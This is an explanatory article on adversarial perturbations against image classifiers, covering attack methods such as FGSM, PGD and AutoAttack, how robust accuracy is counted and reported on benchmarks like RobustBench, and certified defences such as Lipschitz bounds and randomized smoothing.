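# When adversarial perturbations fail to change a classifier's prediction

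## What it means for an adversarial perturbation to fail

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size and chosen to make a classifier err. The input is usually a photograph, and the change is usually too slight for a person to notice. If the classifier's prediction changes, the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Often the prediction stays the same. There may be no change within the size limit that would alter it, the attacker may have failed to find one that would, or the altered image may have fooled the classifier as a digital file but not after being printed and photographed. These outcomes can look alike in a table of results, but they support different conclusions about the classifier.

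The idea is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to compute perturbations, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples". Much stronger attacks have since replaced the ones published in the next few years, but researchers still use the vocabulary of those early papers.

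### Classifiers, logits and margins

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits as Z(x). The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Most networks also pass the logits through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

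The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class y and that of the best other class:

m(x) = Z_y(x) − max Z_i(x), over all classes i other than y

If a network scores a picture of a cat at 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "deer", the margin is 1.5, the difference between the "cat" score and the highest other score. An attack meant to cause any wrong answer has to push the margin below zero. The pixel change needed depends on how steeply the scores vary around the picture, so a large margin alone does not make an input safe.

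To find how changes to the input affect the scores, an attacker usually works with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. This is commonly cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the input while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training differentiates it with respect to the parameters in order to adjust them. One backward pass through the network computes the attacker's whole gradient, which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives approximately how much the loss would rise for a small increase in that value.

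### Norms and the perturbation budget

A perturbation only counts if it is small, and there are several ways to measure that. Write δ for the list of changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that differ at all. (Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once under ℓ0, however many of its three channels change.)

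The same perturbation has very different sizes under these measures. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Suppose an attacker shifts every value by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, an ℓ1 norm of 96 and an ℓ0 norm of 3,072.

A claim that an adversarial perturbation failed needs to state both the norm and the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in that norm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ as the most common setting for CIFAR, but budgets are conventions. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of the usual norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. A budget can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues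 observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier.

### FGSM and PGD

Two attacks recur throughout the literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

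x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, up if an increase raises the loss and down if a decrease does. The method needs only one gradient, but that gradient may not stay accurate over the whole distance.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many shorter steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

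xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value separately. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, had already used the same iteration under the name "basic iterative method". Their clipping rule keeps each value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255.

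One step shows the mechanics. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, starting each run from a random point inside the budget. Partway through such a run, three pixel values might look like this:

| Original value | Value before the step | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
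| 100 | 107 | − | 105 | 105 |
| 250 | 254 | + | 256 | 255 |

In the top row, the value exceeds its budget of 8 and is moved back to the limit. In the middle row, the gradient has changed direction since the run began, so PGD undoes part of an earlier step, which FGSM cannot do. In the bottom row, the budget would allow 258, but pixel values cannot exceed 255.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each test set and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

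### A linear example

For a linear classifier, we can work out by hand whether an attack can succeed. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with one score, f(x) = w·x + b, where a positive score means the correct class. It takes 100 input values, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and the example being attacked scores 0.5.

A perturbation δ shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can be at most ε in size, so the attacker lowers the score most by moving every input by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε × 100 × 0.1 = 10ε. FGSM computes exactly this perturbation, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method involves no approximation for a linear model.

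At ε = 8/255, the largest possible shift is 0.31, so the score stays at 0.19 or higher and any attack with that budget fails. At ε = 16/255, the largest shift is 0.63, the score drops to −0.13, and the attack succeeds. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.05, a little under 13/255. For the same input and classifier, the distance to the boundary is 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 5 in the ℓ1 norm.

If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights. That square root is 1 here, so at 8/255 the shift is about 0.03, a tenth of what the chosen signs achieve. Even at 16/255, where an adversarial example certainly exists, the coin tosses would have to give the right sign on at least 90 of the 100 inputs to change the prediction, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.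 A classifier that keeps its prediction under random noise may therefore have no resistance to a chosen perturbation of the same size.

The factor of ten follows from a general result. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise about √d times as large as the adversarial perturbations they withstand, where d is the number of inputs and both are measured in the ℓ2 norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended this to the other ℓp norms with p of at least 1. For ℓ∞ the factor is, up to constants, the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length, which is 10/1 here. If a single input carries all the weight, the factor falls to 1 because there are no other inputs whose contributions can cancel. For weights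 pointing in a random direction, it is on the order of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Researchers disagree about how far the example carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up as they do in the example. Carlini and Wagner supported this by finding that the logit of the target class rose nearly linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM example crosses from one linear piece of the network into others, and that there is more non-linearity in that direction than in random ones. Both findings can hold, since the logit may rise almost linearly overall even if the line crosses many short linear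 pieces. But because of this non-linearity, a failed FGSM step on a deep network doesn't prove that every attack with the same budget would fail, as it does for a linear model.

### The attacker's goal and access, and adversarial training

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The targeted version of FGSM or PGD lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the correct class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network considered least likely, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 categories, can succeed trivially by confusing two breeds of sled dog. The choice of target changes how often an attack fails. On a network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong class,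 3.47 for a class picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 change of 4 would typically reach the easiest class but not the hardest.

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has to learn from the model's outputs or do without them. NIST divides the query-based black-box methods into those that receive the model's scores, from which the attacker can estimate a gradient, and those that receive only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need the real model's gradient, because they compute the perturbation on a substitute model and then apply it to the real one. Grey-box settings lie in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks the proper test of the worst case. A failed black-box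 attack is weaker evidence of a model's resistance than a failed white-box attack, because the attacker had limited information as well as a limited budget.

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the training data and recomputes them as the model learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first practical version, with half the loss on clean digits and half on FGSM examples. For a linear classifier, training on the worst perturbation amounts to subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin before computing the loss (10ε in the example above), so training favors margins larger than that amount. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size as a control, the error on FGSM examples was 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in another.

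Mądry and colleagues recast the method as two nested problems. The inner one finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss, for which they used PGD, and the outer one adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. The strength of the inner attack matters, because networks they trained on FGSM examples at large ε learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. The method also reduces accuracy on clean images, to 87.3% from 95.2% for the same CIFAR-10 architecture with ordinary training, and requires extra computation to run an attack at every training step.

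### Absent, missed and lost adversarial examples

A perturbation may leave the prediction unchanged for three reasons. The adversarial example may be absent, meaning no point within the budget gets a wrong label. It may be missed, meaning one exists but the search did not find it. Or it may be lost, meaning the attacker found one but it stopped working by the time it reached the target classifier.

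The argument about the linear classifier covered every allowed perturbation at once, so it showed that none succeeds at 8/255. For a deep network, too, only a proof that covers every allowed perturbation (a certificate) can establish that none succeeds. An attack tries a limited number of points, so it can miss a perturbation that succeeds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists, and it therefore treats the accuracy measured under attack as an upper bound.

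Attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist, and the easiest way to expose these misses is to search harder. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at a fixed budget of ε = 0.3. The network classified 95.6% of the test digits correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. For at least 6% of the digits, therefore, FGSM failed even though an adversarial example existed within the budget. These results don't show how many more a longer search would have found.

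Sometimes more steps do not help, because the gradient does not lead toward the decision boundary. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two support vector machine classifiers on a toy problem with two input features. The classifiers differed only in how quickly each training point's influence faded with distance, and both classified the test data perfectly. Gradient descent moved two starting points across the boundary of the classifier with broad influence. When the influence was narrow, large areas of the score were almost flat, and the same two points drifted away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it.

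*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that an attack which maximises a stand-in for the classification error can reach the true maximum of that stand-in and still not produce an error. For example, with ten classes, the correct class might have probability 0.11 at one allowed point and the nine others about 0.099 each. The cross-entropy loss is high, 2.2, but the prediction is still correct. At another allowed point, the correct class might have probability 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The loss is only 0.8, but the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximises the loss will choose the first point, while one who minimises the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival will choose the second.

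Repeated failure on the same inputs suggests, but doesn't prove, that no successful perturbation exists for them. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using 50 images. On one network, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or ran out of queries on about 40 of the images, and it succeeded later on the other 9 or 10. Three versions of the attack, which differed in how they chose a target class, failed on 22, 21 and 21 images, and these were nearly the same images each time. The paper calls such images "genuinely infeasible". That may be right, but the three versions use the same underlying search and could all miss the same perturbations. The choice of search did affect the results in these tests, with an attack called SimBA succeeding on 22–28% of the images and another, Square Attack, on 56–70%. For text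 classifiers, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sensibly concludes that one success is enough to prove vulnerability, but that researchers should report a failure together with the search procedure that produced it.

In lost examples, the attacker's search succeeds, but the perturbation later loses its effect. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, each aimed at the least likely class. The network's accuracy was 1% when the altered images were fed to it directly, and 60% after the team printed them and photographed the printouts with a phone. Accuracy on photographs of the clean images was 71%, so printing and photographing had removed most of the perturbations' effect.

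A perturbation can also fail when it is transferred to a different model. Seven steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0%. When they instead ran the attack on a copy that had received only ordinary training and tested the robust network on the resulting images, it classified 86.0% correctly. The transfer result alone might have suggested that the robust network was almost immune to perturbations of this size, even though a white-box attacker could find adversarial examples for more than a third of the test images in seven steps.

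## How failures are counted and reported

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then flips 360 of those 900 to a wrong class. Researchers can report that experiment in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| Attack success rate on correctly classified images | 360 / 900 | 40% |
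| Share of all images that end up wrong | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |
| Share of all images that the attack flips | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |

Robust accuracy is measured over the whole test set, but "attack success rate" has no fixed denominator. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack flips 360 of those. In some papers, the attack success rate would be 46%, which includes the 100 images that were misclassified before the attack. For targeted attacks, the rate can also depend on whether the image gets the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wanted every image labelled "truck" and only 90 of the 360 flipped images got that label, the targeted success rate is 10% of the correctly classified images.

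*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public RobustBench leaderboard, notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Published figures are therefore upper bounds, based on the images that the classifier still labelled correctly under particular attacks.

The leaderboard's quick-start guide has an example with nearly the same proportions as the table. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page reproduces the output, in which a network labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly and the first attack flips 19 of those. The attack succeeds on 41% of the correctly classified images, and robust accuracy is 54%. Elsewhere the guide computes robust accuracy by subtracting an attack library's success rate from 1, which only works if the library counts images the network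 misclassified before the attack as successes.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at RobustBench, one small network scores 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under attack, while a larger one scores 89.69% and 59.53%. The larger network has the higher robust accuracy, but the small one has the lower attack success rate among correctly classified images, 27% against 34%. That rate leaves out the more than half of the test set that the small network gets wrong without any attack, and the images it does get right are presumably the easy ones. Readers who have both accuracies can calculate this success rate as 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy, which gives 1 − 54/90 = 40% in the example above.

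The choice of denominator may explain much of the result in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026). The team attacked seven networks on four medical image datasets and counted every input that was misclassified after perturbation, whether or not the network had classified it correctly before. The networks were trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned for the medical classes. A network that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Transfer attacks on the vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had average success rates of 84.5–100% depending on the dataset, but the perturbations may have caused few of these errors.

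In the transformer experiments, success rate correlated at only 0.01 with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, although the budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate measure. That's reasonable, but the correlation would also be near zero if success was close to its ceiling at every budget, either because the attacks were strong or because most predictions were already wrong. Each network's accuracy on the clean images would help distinguish these two causes.

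### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a classifier labels every test image correctly, and two attacks each change its prediction on 30% of the images, with 10% of all images affected by both. Together they succeed on 30 + 30 − 10 = 50% of the images. An attacker who can run both needs only one to work on a given image, so robust accuracy is 50%. Averaging the robust accuracies for the two attacks would give 70%. If a paper reports only the two separate success rates, readers can't calculate the combined rate, which could be anywhere from 30% (both attacks succeed on the same images) to 60% (no overlap).

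Some published benchmarks have averaged results across attacks. Croce and colleagues list this among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that tested many combinations of attacks and defences. The same issue arises when researchers test several norms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks tested under more than one kind of perturbation. That figure comes from one author's own testing framework, but some gap is unavoidable unless every attack breaks the same images.

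### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a different set of images would give a somewhat different result. For a rate p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A robust accuracy of 48% has a margin of about ±10 percentage points when measured on 100 images, ±3 on 1,000 and ±1 on 10,000.

The usual margin-of-error formula breaks down when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. We can instead ask how high the true success rate could be without making the result surprising. If an attack works on 3% of images, the chance that it fails on 100 images in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So no successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of trials to get this upper limit, so 1,000 failures in a row would give a limit of 0.3%.

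The quick-start example shows how misleading a small sample can be. Robust accuracy on its 50 images is 52% after a second attack, but the full leaderboard evaluation of the same network gives 59.53%, even though it uses four attacks instead of two. Two extra attacks could hardly have raised the figure on the same images, so the difference must come mainly from which images were sampled. The higher figure is well within the ±14-point margin of error for 50 images.

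Two networks can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest if both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree contribute to the difference. If they disagree on 800 of 10,000 images, the difference between their robust accuracies has a margin of about ±0.55 points, while each accuracy alone has a margin of nearly ±1 point.

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can push robust accuracy up or down, but it doesn't correct the upward bias from adversarial examples that the attack missed. A weak attack run on a million images gives a very precise overestimate of robust accuracy.

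### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, with the same settings for every classifier.

The first attack in AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. This lets it explore the region before refining the most promising candidate. AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations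 from a single start.

The second attack is APGD again, but with a different loss, because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits and the prediction doesn't. The earlier picture of a cat had logits of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "deer", which give "cat" a softmax probability of 0.79. If someone multiplies all the logits by 100, the predictions stay the same for every image, but the probability of "cat" becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them.

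Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(Z_y − max Z_i) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat, the loss equals −1.5/3.0 = −0.5 before and after the multiplication by 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen class and adjusts the denominator. It makes one run toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 in ImageNet. The target only guides the search, and any wrong prediction counts as a success.

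The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within ε. It also uses nine target classes and 100 iterations per run. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes using only the classifier's scores, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

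Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip. This saves computation and still gives the worst case for each image, but it makes the counts for individual attacks misleading. In the quick-start example, the second attack flips only 1 of 27 images, but the first attack had already failed on all 27, so the count doesn't show that the second attack is weaker.

To compare the attacks fairly, Croce and Hein also ran each one separately on the full test set. The results below are robust accuracies for three CIFAR-10 networks: the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and later defences by Atzmon and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The budget was 8/255 for the first network and almost the same, 0.031, for the other two.

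| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks flip nearly the same number of images. On the second, APGD with cross-entropy flips fewer than 2% of the images. Croce and Hein traced this to the scale of the logits. After they divided the logits by a constant, ordinary PGD found far more adversarial examples. On the third, FAB flips no images, and the black-box attack flips more than any gradient-based attack. A researcher who had used only one attack could have reported the second or third network as almost immune.

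AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 networks from published defences, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the original figure, obtained using PGD with 180 restarts, was lower by 0.03 points. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of searches, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) points out that it cannot measure how far its result is from the worst case. The paper's own sets of minimum-norm attacks matched or outperformed AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks in the ℓ∞ norm when compared across a range of budgets.

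### RobustBench and its current standings

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Its organisers repeat the evaluation instead of relying on the submitted figures. They exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, so a standard test would overestimate their robustness.

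The organisers also accept results from other attacks. When one gives a lower figure than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows it as the "best known" robust accuracy. AutoAttack itself prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, so it shouldn't do better than attacks that also use gradients, and a drop of that size suggests that the gradients were misleading. The Xiao network in the table prompted this rule. The original paper had claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4% for the network, but the figure fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one.

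In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry in ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a large network from a 2024 paper on scaling laws, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The newest entries on the list also date from 2024. The second-placed entry adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading network, and AutoAttack gives it a higher score, 75.28%. It ranks second because an attack adapted to the component brings it down to 73.10%. The adaptation replaces the component with an easily differentiated approximation when computing gradients. The same thing has happened twice more, once on CIFAR-10 and once on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

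| Original network | Best known, original | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Best known, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the component appears to improve the network by one to two points under AutoAttack, but the network does slightly worse than the original under the adapted attack. The apparent improvement most likely arose because AutoAttack failed. A gain of a point or two under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of improvement when the new design also changes how gradients pass through the network.

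*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a network with one billion parameters trained on a dataset of one billion images. The developers measured this themselves. The best ImageNet entry on RobustBench had 59.56% in mid-2024.

*VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for leaving out networks with ordinary training, which readers need in order to see how much clean accuracy a defence loses. The CIFAR-10 list does have one, in last place, with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. The leading robust network scores only about a percentage point lower on clean images. That understates the loss, because the ordinary network is much smaller and a larger one would probably score higher. *VanillaBench* finds that the gap has narrowed over the years but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

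### What a report has to state

A reader can only interpret a failed attack if the report describes the attack, the classifier and the images. The following details can all change the result:

- The norm and ε, together with the scale of the pixel values. Curl and colleagues rescale their images to run from −1 to 1. A change of 8/255 on that scale is only 4/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.
- The number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. More steps and restarts exposed further adversarial examples in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The number of steps isn't enough by itself, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving after a few iterations.
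- The loss. Croce and Hein ran APGD on 43 networks with the same number of iterations each time. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR.
- Whether the attack was targeted, and whether it had to reach the target to count as a success. On one network, untargeted APGD with DLR left 48.41% of images correctly classified, and runs toward nine different targets left 35.93%, with any wrong class counting as a success in both.
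- The attacker's access to the model, and for a black-box attack, the number of queries.
- The number of images and how the researchers chose them, the clean accuracy, and the denominator of any success rate.
- How the researchers combined the results if they used several attacks.

Naming a standard test covers much of this list. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its evaluation in one sentence, as AutoAttack under several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 validation images. That sentence specifies nearly everything about the attack because AutoAttack fixes the steps, losses, restarts and targets. It would not be enough for a custom version, such as the one in the quick-start guide, which uses only two of the four attacks. Curl and colleagues list seven attacks and give the number of iterations, but their description of the implementation omits the step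 size and the number of restarts.

A fully reported attack can still be weak. In the best-known checklist, published in 2019, Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and check that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could report robust accuracy that was far too high.

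There is little evidence on how often papers leave these details out. Talluri reviewed the methods of nine sources on robustness evaluation published from 2020 to 2026 and criticised the field for relying on single norms and for testing randomised defences with too few random draws. Nine sources picked for their relevance are too few to estimate how common any omission is. Talluri also notes that none of the nine sources studied how practitioners interpret robustness figures.

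## Proofs that a perturbation must fail

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, so it holds however skilled the attacker is. For the linear classifier, we could get one by adding up the weights. For deep networks, researchers limit how fast the scores can change with the input, take a vote over the predictions for noisy copies of the input, or bound the values that allowed inputs can produce at each layer.

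A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a model which is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at the stated budget.

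### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a network's logits, with both distances measured in the ℓ2 norm, this means

‖Z(x + δ) − Z(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

To change the prediction, a perturbation has to close the gap between the correct class and some rival, and that gap is at least the margin m(x). The shortest way to close it is to lower the correct logit by m/2 and raise the rival by m/2, which moves the logit vector a distance of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it can't change the prediction if

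‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.71. The cat picture with a margin of 1.5 would have a radius of 1.06 if L were 1, but only 0.011 if L were 100. Multiplying every logit by 100 can leave PGD without a usable gradient, but it raises the margin and L by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, but finding a useful L is harder. The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually much larger than necessary, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches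 most. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.007.

Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One approach adds a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix toward orthogonality, but this controls the constant only approximately. Most published methods instead compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always satisfies the limit. Training must also produce large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gives correct certificates that cover only perturbations too small to matter. A common loss function penalises every image whose margin is below √2 · L · ε.

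Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, yet its certified radius is about 0.24.

Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and according to the tutorial, no known transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The program that issues the certificates can also be wrong. A popular way to estimate the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues formally checked a certifier of this kind and found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of an earlier one. In one demonstration, that implementation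 certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within that radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals. It turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote:

1. Choose a noise level σ and make many copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
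2. Run the original classifier on each copy. The class with the most votes is the prediction of the new, smoothed classifier.
3. From the vote counts, calculate a lower confidence bound p_A on the probability of the winning class and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the certified ℓ2 radius, R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give positions of 1.28 and −1.28, so for σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

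The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, which a perturbation shifts by ‖δ‖₂. Of all decision boundaries that start with 90% of the cloud on the correct side, a flat plane at right angles to the shift loses votes fastest. The centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from that plane, so the vote is tied once the cloud has moved by 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier is.

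Nobody can compute the class probabilities exactly, so the guarantee depends on sampling. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 copies "cat". The 99.9% confidence lower bound on the probability of "cat" is about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if it labels all 1,000 copies "cat", the radius is at most about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, all labeled "cat", the radius reaches 1.9, but each image takes a hundred times as much computation. Both sample sizes leave a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

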